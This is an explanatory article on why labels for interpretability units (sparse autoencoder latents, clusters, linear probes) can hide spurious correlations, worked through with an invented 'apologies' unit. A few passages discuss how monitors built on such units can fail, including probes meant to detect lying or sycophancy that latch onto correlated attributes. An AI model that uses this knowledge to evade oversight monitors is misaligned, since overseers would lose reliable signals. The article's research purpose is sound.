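# Spurious correlations hidden behind discovered concept labels

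## Discovered concepts, their labels, and the regularities that labels leave out

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. As the network processes a text or an image, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and nobody assigns those numbers a meaning in advance. Much interpretability work involves finding an internal quantity that rises and falls with a recognisable topic or property, and giving it a short label, such as "apologies" or "Arabic text". People then rely on the label to explain a model's behaviour, look for unwanted tendencies in it, or monitor it in use.

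A description of this sort can be accurate but incomplete. For example, nearly every passage that activates the "apologies" quantity might contain an apology, but a certain digit might also appear in those passages far more often than in other apologies. The description doesn't mention the digit. If the digit is not part of the concept, and the association may well vanish in other data, the association is a spurious correlation hidden behind a concept label.

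### Two routes to a unit

A unit, also called a "feature" or "latent", is any internal quantity of a network that someone treats as representing a concept. A unit can be a single neuron, but neurons in language models tend to respond to several unrelated things at once, so researchers often look for other kinds of units. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does, or they can start from a concept and look for a part that matches it.

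The most popular tool for breaking activations into parts is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give the standard recipe. Let x be the list of activations at some point in the model. An encoder turns x into another list z, which may be much longer than x, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z. Call the rebuilt version x̂. Training minimises

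‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second grows with the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. (A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the K largest entries.) The thought behind this is that a large body of text touches on a great many concepts while any one sentence touches on few, so a code with few non-zero entries might end up with one entry per concept. Each entry of z is then a unit. Note that nothing in the formula refers to concepts. It rewards good reconstruction from few entries, and an entry can serve that purpose while mixing several patterns, or while losing part of its apparent concept to a more specific entry, which researchers call absorption.

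Clustering is an older method with the same aim. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) starts with the vectors that BERT, a 2018 Google language model, computes for each word in its context. An algorithm repeatedly merges groups of similar vectors, each time choosing the merger that least increases the spread within groups. The researchers chose 1,000 clusters to avoid both huge clusters and many tiny ones, then labelled them by hand. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reuses this procedure and adds the vector that represents a whole sentence. The unit in this approach is the cluster, which is active on a word when the word's vector falls inside it.

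Someone who already knows which concept they want can skip concept discovery and train a probe. They collect inputs with and without the concept, record the model's activations x on each, and fit a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. A linear classifier consists of a direction w and a constant b, and it predicts that the concept is present whenever w·x + b is above zero. The direction w is called a concept activation vector, or CAV.

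People choose a probe's label before training it, but they label the units of an SAE or a clustering only after finding them. Peng and colleagues think this difference explains much of the disagreement over SAEs. In one evaluation they review, covering 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE entries did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. They think SAEs are worth using when nobody knows yet what to look for. That seems sensible, but both approaches still have a problem with labels. In each case, a training procedure fits some quantity to data and somebody attaches a few words to it, which may not describe everything the procedure found.

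### What it is to label a unit

To label a unit "apologies" is to claim that it is active when an apology is present and inactive otherwise. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) makes this kind of claim precise by treating a label as picking out a set of strings. The label then claims that, for every input in a test set, the neuron's activation is above zero if and only if the input belongs to that set. The label "years between 2000 and 2003" can therefore fail in two ways, because the neuron may be inactive on "2001" or active on "pizza".

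That definition requires two choices. The first is what counts as active, since activations come in degrees. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) mentions two options: any value above zero, or any value above a high percentile of that neuron's own activations. The percentile threshold admits only the strongest cases, and a regularity common among those may be rare among weaker ones. The second choice is what falls under the label. Huang and colleagues remark that whether "between X and Y" includes X and Y depends on the context and the things being discussed. It is similarly unclear whether "apologies" includes "we regret to inform you."

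The claim is usually false if taken strictly. Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019. GPT-4 had written the neurons' labels and scored them highly. On average, 64% of the strings that fitted a label activated the neuron, and only half of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the label. A label can score well and still do this badly, depending on which examples the scorer sees. But these error rates don't show whether the errors have anything in common.

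### When something is left over

Take three yes-or-no facts about a passage. C is that the unit is active, L is that the label applies, and D is that the passage has some extra attribute, for instance a digit. D is unlabelled structure, or an unlabelled pattern, when C still depends on D once L is fixed:

P(C | L, D) ≠ P(C | L, not D)

or the same inequality with "not L" in place of L.

D has to be more common among the tagged examples, the inputs on which the unit is active, than among other passages that the label fits equally well. Most of the tagged examples presumably contain the word "sorry", for instance, but so do most apologies, so the label already accounts for that.

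If the label were perfect, so that the unit was active on all apologies and on nothing else, fixing L would fix C, and D could make no further difference. An unlabelled pattern is therefore always a pattern in the label's mistakes, which cannot be random with respect to D. The apologies that fail to activate the unit, or the other passages that do activate it, differ systematically in D from the cases the label gets right.

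The definition also can't be applied if every apology in the corpus contains the digit, because one of the probabilities would be undefined without apologies that lack it. The unit might detect only the digit, and counts among apologies would not reveal this. Only passages without an apology could show this, if the unit were active on those with the digit and inactive on those without it.

The same condition has other names. In the fairness literature, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines "equalized odds": a prediction must be independent of a protected attribute, such as race, given the true outcome. If C is the prediction, L the outcome and D the attribute, an unlabelled pattern is exactly a violation of equalized odds. With yes-or-no variables, this means the unit's hit rate or false-alarm rate differs between passages with D and passages without it.

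Work on concept bottleneck models supplies a way to measure how much is left over. These are networks that first predict a list of named concepts and then base their final answer on those predictions. "Leakage" occurs when the predicted concepts carry information that the true concepts don't. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as the information that the predicted concepts give about the final answer when one already knows the true concepts. Carried over to labels, the quantity is

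I(C; D | L) = H(C | L) − H(C | D, L)

where H stands for remaining uncertainty. It is the amount by which learning D reduces one's uncertainty about whether the unit is active, given that one already knows whether the label applies, and it is zero when there is no unlabelled pattern. Makonnen and colleagues estimate their version by training one classifier with the extra information and one without, then comparing their errors. A few of their estimates came out negative, which the true quantity can't be, so small values deserve some suspicion.

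An unlabelled pattern is not always spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, use the usual statistical sense, in which a correlation is spurious if it is coincidental or comes from some outside variable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, find that machine-learning researchers use the term more loosely in practice, judging a correlation by its effect on a model's performance or on their wider aims. Under either usage, a pattern may be unlabelled simply because the label is too broad. If a unit labelled "apologies" tracks apologies from customer-service departments, the formality of the prose is an unlabelled pattern, and the remedy is a longer label. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is beneficial. A model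 that must recognise reptiles from a list of concepts that omits "scales" will do badly unless the missing information gets in some other way. But this argument concerns accuracy, and an accurate model does not make the label "apologies" more informative to someone who takes it literally.

### A digit among the apologies

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An SAE trained on a language model has a unit labelled "apologies". A researcher draws 2,000 passages that contain an apology, 1,000 on which the unit is active and 1,000 on which it is inactive. She counts how many in each group contain the digit 7.

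| Passages with an apology | Contain a 7 | No 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active (tagged) | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |
| Unit inactive (untagged) | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The digit appears in 18% of the tagged passages and 4% of the others, a ratio of 4.5. The odds ratio is (180/820) ÷ (40/960), or about 5.3.

The odds ratio is the more useful figure, because the researcher chose to sample equal numbers of tagged and untagged passages, and their proportions in the corpus may be quite different. If half of all apologies in the corpus activate the unit, then 82% of apologies with a 7 activate it, compared with 46% of those without. If a tenth of all apologies activate it, the figures fall to 33% and 9%. The odds ratio is about 5.3 in both cases.

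Although that looks large, the digit explains little of what the unit does. More than four-fifths of the tagged passages contain no 7, so a person who skims ten of them may well miss the pattern. If passages where the unit is active and passages where it is inactive are equally common, learning whether a passage contains a 7 removes about 0.04 of the one bit of uncertainty about whether the unit is active.

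### Three readings of the same counts

The digit may only accompany the apologies that the unit picks out, without affecting the unit. For example, the unit might respond to apologies in customer-service letters, which quote order numbers and dates. Deleting the sevens from those letters would then leave the unit just as active. Counting can show whether the association exists in the corpus, but not whether the digit affects the unit. The researcher can count again within customer-service letters and within everything else. If the gap disappears in both groups, she has a good candidate for its cause, but she can only split the data by attributes she has thought of.

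The unit may instead respond to the digit, so that a 7 in the passage raises its activation. Testing this requires changing the 7 to a 3, leaving the rest of the passage alone, and checking whether the activation changes. This counterfactual pair separates the effect of the digit from that of the order numbers, the formal tone and anything else that appears with it in the corpus.

The model's output might also depend on the digit through this unit. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses. A unit can respond to sevens even if nothing later in the network uses that response. Testing whether the network uses it requires intervening in the model while it runs, for instance by setting the unit to zero. A more specific test is to run the passage with the 7 but give the unit the value it has on the edited passage with the 3. If the output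 shifts as it does when the digit itself changes, the digit's influence passes through the unit. Just editing the digit and watching the output wouldn't show this, since the model may pick up the digit elsewhere.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability papers often report evidence of one kind as though it were evidence of another. For example, if activations at some layer predict when a model will refuse a harmful request, this shows that refusal is decodable from that layer. It doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, because something earlier in the network could be causing both. The paper places automatically written labels at the lowest level of evidence, association, because predicting when a unit is active doesn't confirm that the unit has any causal role. The table above is also evidence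 only of association.

The differences matter once somebody acts on the label. Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot apologises to customers, and sets a monitor to record an apology whenever the unit is active. If half of all apologies activate the unit, the monitor catches 82% of those that contain a 7 and 46% of the rest, so a department whose order numbers contain many sevens will seem to apologise unusually often. The company then switches to order codes made of letters. If the unit responds to the digit, recorded apologies drop although the chatbot apologises as often as before. If the unit instead responds to a kind of apology that often happened to contain a 7, the change of codes makes no difference, and the monitor keeps missing other kinds of apology. A page of prices with many sevens and no apology might also activate the unit, but the counts can't show whether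 it would, since every passage in them contains an apology.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that a crude monitor that flags both the recognition of deception and the mechanisms that cause it can still be useful, since it would at least help to catch those mechanisms. They add that a merely correlated signal may be acceptable if the correlation holds in the data where people use it. But it may not hold. Ye and colleagues cite networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on the metal tokens in scans from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. Such a network can appear accurate until someone uses it on scans from a hospital where the tokens no longer correlate with pneumonia.

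## How a unit found without supervision comes to mix patterns

Many of the units that people now label come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and nobody chooses what those units will stand for. There are several ways SAE training can make a unit for apologies also respond to a digit, and they leave different traces in the examples.

### What the training rewards

The SAE receives a list of activations x from the language model, whose own weights stay fixed. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and applies a step σ that sets most entries to zero:

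z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

In the plainest design, called ReLU, σ replaces negative numbers with zero. In a TopK design it keeps only the k largest entries. Each row of W_enc is a direction, and a unit's value is large when x points strongly that way. The decoder then adds up one stored direction per active unit, multiplied by that unit's value:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training starts from random weights and adjusts the two matrices and the two lists of constants to lower the average loss, which is the reconstruction error plus the penalty on activity. If two dictionaries reconstruct equally well with equal activity, they have the same loss, even if one has a unit that is active only on apologies and the other has a unit that is active on both apologies and sevens.

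In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) treat the problem as data compression. The rate is the average number of active units, and the distortion is the reconstruction error. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which measures how much the units mix concepts. Measuring it requires knowing the true concepts, so they use artificial activations, made by adding together a known direction for each concept present. These directions are perpendicular to each other. A unit's impurity is 1 minus the squared cosine between its direction and the closest concept's direction. Impurity is zero for a pure unit and one half for an equal blend of two concepts.

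On such data, a dictionary of pure units has distortion plus rate equal to the average number of concepts present, because each active unit removes one concept's worth of error. Suppose every passage contains five concepts and the SAE can use only three units. Pure units then leave an error of at least two. But if two of the five concepts always appear together, one unit pointing along their sum can reconstruct both, and the error falls to one.

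Mencattini and colleagues prove that whenever the best SAE at a given rate mixes concepts, a pure SAE with equally low error must use more active units. The number of extra units depends on how often concepts occur together in the training data. The proof assumes that concepts are perpendicular and that units are plain sums of them, which may not hold for real activations. Without either assumption, a weaker result still holds, that requiring purer units can never lower the achievable rate or error.

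### Unrelated patterns on one unit

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that every concept can have its own unit only if there are at least as many units as concepts. Nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents, but even very wide SAEs seem to miss some. Researchers also think that language models fit in more concepts than they have neurons by letting the directions for different concepts overlap slightly. A unit that measures the "apology" direction would then pick up a little of any concept whose direction overlaps with it, and a strong instance of that concept might activate the unit.

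However, a unit that appears mixed may have the wrong label. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches units to attributes that people have annotated. One unit may be the best match for "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat". The unit could mix all three, or it could represent "yellow" while other units represent the body part.

### Concepts that occur together

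Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study merging in the smallest possible case, an SAE with a single unit and data with two concepts. Call the concepts A and B, give them perpendicular directions of length one, and let B occur only where A does. A appears alone in 30% of inputs and together with B in 10%. A unit that points exactly along A misses B every time, so its average error is 0.10. Now tilt the unit towards B by an angle θ, using the same direction for encoding and decoding. The average error becomes

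0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

The first term is the error that the tilt causes on inputs that contain A alone, and the second is the error on inputs that contain both A and B. For a small tilt, the first term grows with the square of the angle while the second falls in proportion to the angle itself, so a small tilt always lowers the total error. The total is lowest at about 17 degrees, where it is 0.07. At that angle, the unit contains B at roughly 0.3 times the weight of A.

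A unit can mix A and B even when B also appears without A. When B appeared in 20% of inputs with A and 10% of inputs without it, the trained unit included some of B, although a strong enough sparsity penalty prevented this. When B was rarer alongside A than elsewhere, the unit included a negative amount of B, and a larger penalty did not help. When A and B were independent, the unit did not mix them. The mixing also depended on the SAE having too few units. With one unit for each concept, it separated the correlated pair correctly.

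To look for merging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside a copy without the extra units. If an old unit had represented part of a concept that now has a unit of its own, the old unit's decoder direction should shift along the new one. They subtracted the shift expected along 64 random directions. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, they tested SAEs with 128 to 65,536 units. The excess shift was far larger at 4,096 units and below, but it stayed above zero in every SAE. Some merging is therefore probably normal, though an average over all units doesn't show which concepts have merged in any one unit.

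### Absorption and the word "short"

Widening the SAE reduces merging but worsens another fault, in which a unit stays inactive on some examples of the pattern it seems to detect. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports this fault. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found it while looking for units that detect a word's first letter. They prompted Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words and examined published SAEs for the model. Unit 6510 of one SAE seemed to detect words that start with S. It had an F1 score of 0.81, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S-words it catches. Yet it was inactive on "short", even though the model can identify that word's first letter and a probe on the same activations classified it correctly.

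Unit 1085 is active on "short", "SHORT" and other variants. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the figure for unit 6510. But it activates about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S direction on "short". Setting unit 1085 to zero weakened the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other unit. After the researchers removed the S direction from unit 1085, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect, so the unit had absorbed the fact that "short" begins with S.

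The paper also proves that this lowers the loss. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short". The activation is s + t for the word "short" and s for other words that start with S. Let δ be a number between 0 and 1, and let the two units be as follows.

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value on other S-words | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" unit | s − δt | s | 1 | 1 − δ |
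| "Short" unit | t | t + δs | 0 | 1 |

On "short", the decoder produces (1 − δ)s + t + δs = s + t, so reconstruction is perfect for any δ. But the total activity on "short" is 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty falls steadily as δ rises and is lowest at δ = 1, when the "starts with S" unit is inactive on the word. In a toy experiment, the general concept occurred in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always together with the general one. Full absorption (δ = 1) cuts the average activity there from 0.30 to 0.25, and the trained SAE learned this solution.

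The exception looks arbitrary to someone reading the label, because nothing about the spelling of "short" explains it. Another dictionary entry causes it, but that entry is not shown in the label or the tagged examples. The tagged examples cannot include "short" either, because the unit is inactive on it. Being the word "short" is therefore an unlabelled pattern that makes activation less likely among words that fit the label.

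The overlap between the two concepts needn't be perfect. When 5% of the specific concept's occurrences came without the general one, the general unit stayed active on inputs containing both, but at 0.67 instead of 1.00. Counting only strong activations could miss those cases too.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably undercounted it, because they counted only cases where one absorbing unit dominated and the main unit was entirely inactive. But they measured absorption only for first letters, where thousands of specific words share one general property. A concept such as apology, which has fewer obvious subdivisions, may not be affected as much.

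Some designers have tried to remove absorption by changing the loss. A Matryoshka SAE trains each of several nested subsets of its units to reconstruct the input on its own, which discourages gaps in the general units. But the smallest subsets are in effect very narrow SAEs, and *Feature Hedging* finds that they merge correlated concepts more. Tuning the weight on each subset improves the balance between absorption and merging but eliminates neither.

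### Known concepts with an adjustable correlation

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to practice than toy data with idealised activations, using real language models. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 training sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain, such as news or science. They then varied the correlation between two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, from 0 to 1.0. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B without changing the models.

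Each concept was matched to the unit whose activation correlated best with it, and that correlation was measured again on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts were independent. A unit that had learned "positive science" would do worse on this test than one that had learned "science". Probes trained on the labels did best throughout, but they and most other methods got worse once the correlation between concepts in the training data passed 0.5. Sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between pairs of activations, held steady until that correlation reached 1.0, where the two concepts can no longer be told apart from the data alone.

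That looks like learning the confound, but a second measurement makes this less clear. Mueller and colleagues also measured how many concepts each unit helps to predict and how many units each concept needs. Most units helped with only one concept, but the concepts were spread over many units, and predictions kept improving until a probe could use at least ten. So the main failure was splitting concepts across units rather than merging them. This is compatible with *Feature Hedging*, because these SAEs presumably had more units than they needed for the only four concepts that varied. The measure is also an average, so a few confounded units would barely change it.

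However, raising one unit at a time affected other concepts more than its own, on average. The researchers set a unit to five times its maximum and divided the effect on its own concept by the total effect on the others. For ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the mean ratio was 0.25, so the side effects were about four times the intended effect. The ratio was the same whether the training correlation was 0.1 or 0.9, which suggests that correlations in the SAE's training data weren't the main cause. But these SAEs weren't very sparse, with about half their units active at a time, compared with under 1% in the SAEs trained on ordinary text.

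### The shape each design assumes

A unit can also pick up extra patterns because the SAE cannot draw the right boundary around its concept. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that every choice of activation function σ assumes something about how concepts lie in activation space. A ReLU unit is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. A TopK unit is active only where its value is among the k largest, so its region is wedge-shaped. TopK also assumes that every input needs about the same number of units.

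Concepts need not fit either assumption. Days of the week, for example, may lie on a circle, and a story in which the model plays a role may need many more dimensions than a true-or-false property. On artificial clusters, ReLU units did badly at picking out a cluster that no flat boundary could separate, and TopK SAEs poorly reconstructed concepts with more than k dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues propose an alternative, SpaDE, in which a unit's activity depends on the distance between the input and a stored example point. SpaDE did better on both tests, though they were designed around the weaknesses it addresses. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, the sparse shift autoencoders recovered concepts better than SpaDE.

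If apologies occupy a curved region, a flat boundary that includes most of them will also include some nearby text, such as complaints. Under TopK, a passage rich in other concepts can also push the apology unit out of the top k, leaving it inactive. In both cases, the label's errors could follow a pattern that comes from the SAE's design.

### Whether the unit turns up again

If a pattern belongs to the model, it should also appear in a second SAE trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, only 30% of units were shared between runs. TopK SAEs varied more between runs than ReLU SAEs. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list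 of the features the model truly uses.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes the usual procedure for deciding which units two SAEs share. An algorithm pairs the units of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A unit counts as shared if both pairings agree and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7.

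*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on different amounts of data. It compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Training tokens | Shared units, ReLU | Shared units, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

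Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so good reconstruction is little evidence that a unit will recur. The encoder and decoder pairings agreed much more often than the units were similar. At 5 million tokens, they agreed for 66.6% of units in BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs. But agreement doesn't always make a pairing meaningful. In one moderately similar ReLU pair, the automated label of the first unit was about cancer and medical research, while its partner's was about mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three pairs the paper describes have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs began from the same random weights. Runs with different starting weights might agree less.

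A unit that doesn't recur across runs may still reflect something the model represents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) find that the units that recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable units matter little individually, and most of them respond to rare surface forms. But groups of unstable units span similar regions of activation space from run to run, though each run divides those regions differently. A digit is a surface form, so a unit that responds to it could easily be missing from a second dictionary even though the model still represents the digit.

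The opposite mistake is also possible, because the threshold of 0.7 is too lenient to show whether a unit contains an extra pattern. A pure unit and one tilted 17 degrees towards a second concept have a cosine of 0.96. Even an equal blend of two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.71 with each and would just pass. A unit labelled "apologies" can therefore recur in a second SAE without the digit.

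### Where the digit could come from

In the invented example, a 7 appears in 18% of the apologies that activate the unit and 4% of those that don't. Suppose first that the unit responds to two unrelated patterns, apologies and sevens. The tagged examples would then include price lists and dates with no apology in them. Someone reading a random selection would probably notice, because sevens are common. The researcher's table leaves out such passages, but it includes forty apologies with a 7 that didn't activate the unit. A 7 is therefore not always enough to activate it, which is one reason to doubt this explanation.

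Merging would be harder to spot. If apologies in the SAE's training data often came with order numbers, the unit's direction might point slightly towards digits. A 7 alone would add too little to activate the unit, but it could push a weak apology over the threshold. Nearly all tagged examples would contain an apology, and those with a 7 would tend to contain weaker ones, such as a passing "we regret the delay". Other digits should also be unusually common, unless something in the data is specific to the 7.

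With absorption, the unit might not respond to the digit at all. If more specific units are active in its place on condolences and apologies between friends, which seldom contain numbers, the general unit is active only on the remaining customer-service letters. Sevens are then common among its tagged examples only because such letters contain them. The tagged examples would look like ordinary apologies of a rather narrow kind. Evidence of absorption would come from the apologies on which the general unit is inactive, where one of the specific units should be active. If a specific unit had instead absorbed apologies with order numbers, sevens would be rarer among the tagged examples than among other apologies.

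To find out whether the pattern is specific to one SAE, the researcher can train more SAEs from different starting weights, find the unit in each that most closely matches hers, and count the sevens again. If the excess disappears, it probably came from how the first SAE happened to divide up the activations. If it persists, the cause could be in the language model, but it could also be in the text, because all the SAEs learned from the same passages.

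## How a detector trained for a named concept learns something else

The researcher could train a probe on passages with and without an apology instead of searching a dictionary for an apology unit. But the probe learns only from her examples, not from her definition of an apology, so it could end up detecting anything else that separates the two sets.

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 passages with an apology come from customer-service letters, as do 100 of the 1,000 passages without one. A classifier that detects customer-service letters and ignores apologies would classify 90% of these passages correctly.

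### Many directions fit the same examples

A probe turns the activations x into a probability that the concept is present:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Training adjusts the direction w and the constant b to minimise

−(1/n₊) Σ₊ log p(x) − (1/n₋) Σ₋ log(1 − p(x))

where the first sum runs over the n₊ examples with the concept and the second over the n₋ examples without it. Each term is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct.

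If there are more activations than examples, this loss cannot determine a unique direction. With 100 examples and 10,000 activations, requiring w to give each example a particular score means solving 100 linear equations in 10,000 unknowns. Unless some examples are weighted sums of others, a solution exists even if the labels are random. There are also 9,900 independent directions perpendicular to all 100 examples. Adding any of these to w leaves every training score unchanged but can change the scores on new inputs.

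Once w separates the examples, doubling w and b makes every correct answer more confident, so the loss keeps falling and never reaches a minimum. The direction then depends on the fitting algorithm. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) explains that plain gradient descent approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two sets, while Adam, a popular alternative, gives noticeably different results. The direction with the widest gap needn't correspond to the concept. If all the apologies came from letters and none of the other passages did, a direction that responded to both apologies and letters would usually leave a wider gap than one that responded only to apologies.

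### A horse detector that has never seen a horse

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much of a probe's accuracy can come from such correlates. They used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each object, they trained a probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't. All 148 probes separated their training images perfectly. The researchers then trained a second probe for each object without showing it the object at all. For horses, the procedure was:

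1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run this probe on more images without horses, and keep those it wrongly flags until there are 50.
3. Train a new probe that treats these 50 false positives as its positive examples, with the original 50 horseless images as negatives.
4. Test both probes on the same 200 new images, half of which contain a horse.

The ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy, and the probes trained on false positives averaged 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two directions for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for sinks and toilets, which tend to appear in similar rooms.

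Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. The 74% shows that a probe can score well without a single true example, so good accuracy is weak evidence that a probe detects the concept it is named for. The cosine similarity is harder to interpret. The false positives are images that score highly along the first probe's direction, so a second probe trained to pick them out will tend to point the same way, whatever that direction represents. Some of them may also show animals that look like horses, such as cows, rather than just sharing a horse's background.

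Pictures give more direct evidence of spurious correlations. When the researchers generated images to match the car probe's direction, the images contained vegetation and stretches of road. Both became much fainter when the researchers subtracted the part of the direction shared with the false-positive probe. The building probe often responded to the upper corners of an image, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. This pattern showed up in maps of the image regions that each probe responded to. The images that best matched a direction were less useful for finding spurious correlations.

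### Measuring whether a probe matches its name

The paper proposes several measures to use alongside accuracy. "Hard accuracy" is accuracy on test images whose backgrounds the researchers have replaced with random ones. The segmentation score is the share of a probe's positive evidence that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's score moves when an edit, such as a mirror flip, leaves the object in place. If the edit changes the activations by Δ, and w has length one, robustness is the average over images of

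1 − |w·Δ| / ‖Δ‖

The researchers tried other ways of fitting the direction. A pooled probe adds up each type of activation over the whole image before weighting it, so a pattern counts equally wherever it appears. An outline-trained probe learns to predict which parts of the image contain the object.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
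| Standard | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Standard, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Outline-trained | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Outline-trained, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |
| Average of both directions, pooled | 0.848 | 0.586 | 0.205 | 0.968 |

With new backgrounds, the standard probe did little better than guessing. Pooling helped without lowering accuracy, probably because it leaves far fewer weights to fit and so fewer accidental ways to separate the training images. Training on outlines helped more, but it lowered ordinary accuracy and requires someone to mark the outlines. Even the best hard accuracy was only 0.607, so some of the drop may come from how ResNet50 handles such artificial images and not from the probes.

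The probe is less robust than its scores suggest. In a space with many thousands of dimensions, a random direction would be nearly perpendicular to almost any change, so it would score close to 1. A score of 0.938 therefore means that changing the background moves activations far more along the probe's direction than along a random one.

More training images also improved the standard probes, but not a simpler probe that points from the average activation without the object to the average with it. If 99 of 100 horse images show a pasture, the one exception hardly changes the average, whereas a classifier can adjust its boundary to classify that image correctly. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy can also be a mistake, because later layers tend to give more accurate probes that may match the concept less well.

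### Which of two attributes the classifier follows

If two attributes always occur together in the training data, a classifier could learn either one. In one series of experiments using Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, researchers trained classifiers to tell Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. A classifier that had learned to recognise code would group the Spanish prose with the English prose. The fine-tuned model grouped it with the Spanish code, so it had learned to recognise the language instead.

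The experimenters ran the same test on 663 pairs drawn from 37 attributes, using both fine-tuning, which updates the whole model, and probes, which leave it unchanged. Each attribute had a "feature strength", a single number that works much like a chess rating. When attributes A and B, with strengths s_A and s_B, conflict, the classifier's average log-odds in favour of A are roughly s_A − s_B. Using strengths estimated without a given pair, the experimenters correctly predicted which attribute would win in that pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuning.

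For probes, a short calculation explains most of this. Let a be the change in average activation when A is present, and b the change when B is present. Every training passage has both attributes or neither, so the two training averages differ by a + b, and a simple probe points along that sum. A passage with A but not B lies, on average, (a − b)/2 from the midpoint between the training averages. Its score is therefore

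(a + b)·(a − b)/2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2

which is positive if A moves the activations more than B does. The probe follows whichever attribute has the larger effect on the activations, regardless of which one its name refers to.

Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest attributes, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. If another attribute happened to accompany the lies in the training data, a probe meant to detect lies would therefore usually learn that attribute instead. Naming the intended attribute in the prompt usually shifted fine-tuned classifiers toward it but barely affected probes. Training data that broke the correlation helped both. Adding examples of one of the two missing combinations of attributes, labeled according to the weaker attribute, corrected the classifier on the other combination in 69% of cases.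 It mostly failed when the stronger attribute was much stronger than the other.

These results are preliminary. Language models wrote and checked most of the passages, and the experimenters did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong. The correlations in the experiments were also perfect, unlike those in most real data. The researcher's collection includes 100 apologies that are not in letters and 100 letters that contain no apology, so it provides some evidence for training her probe to distinguish apologies from letters.

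### Searching for truth without labels

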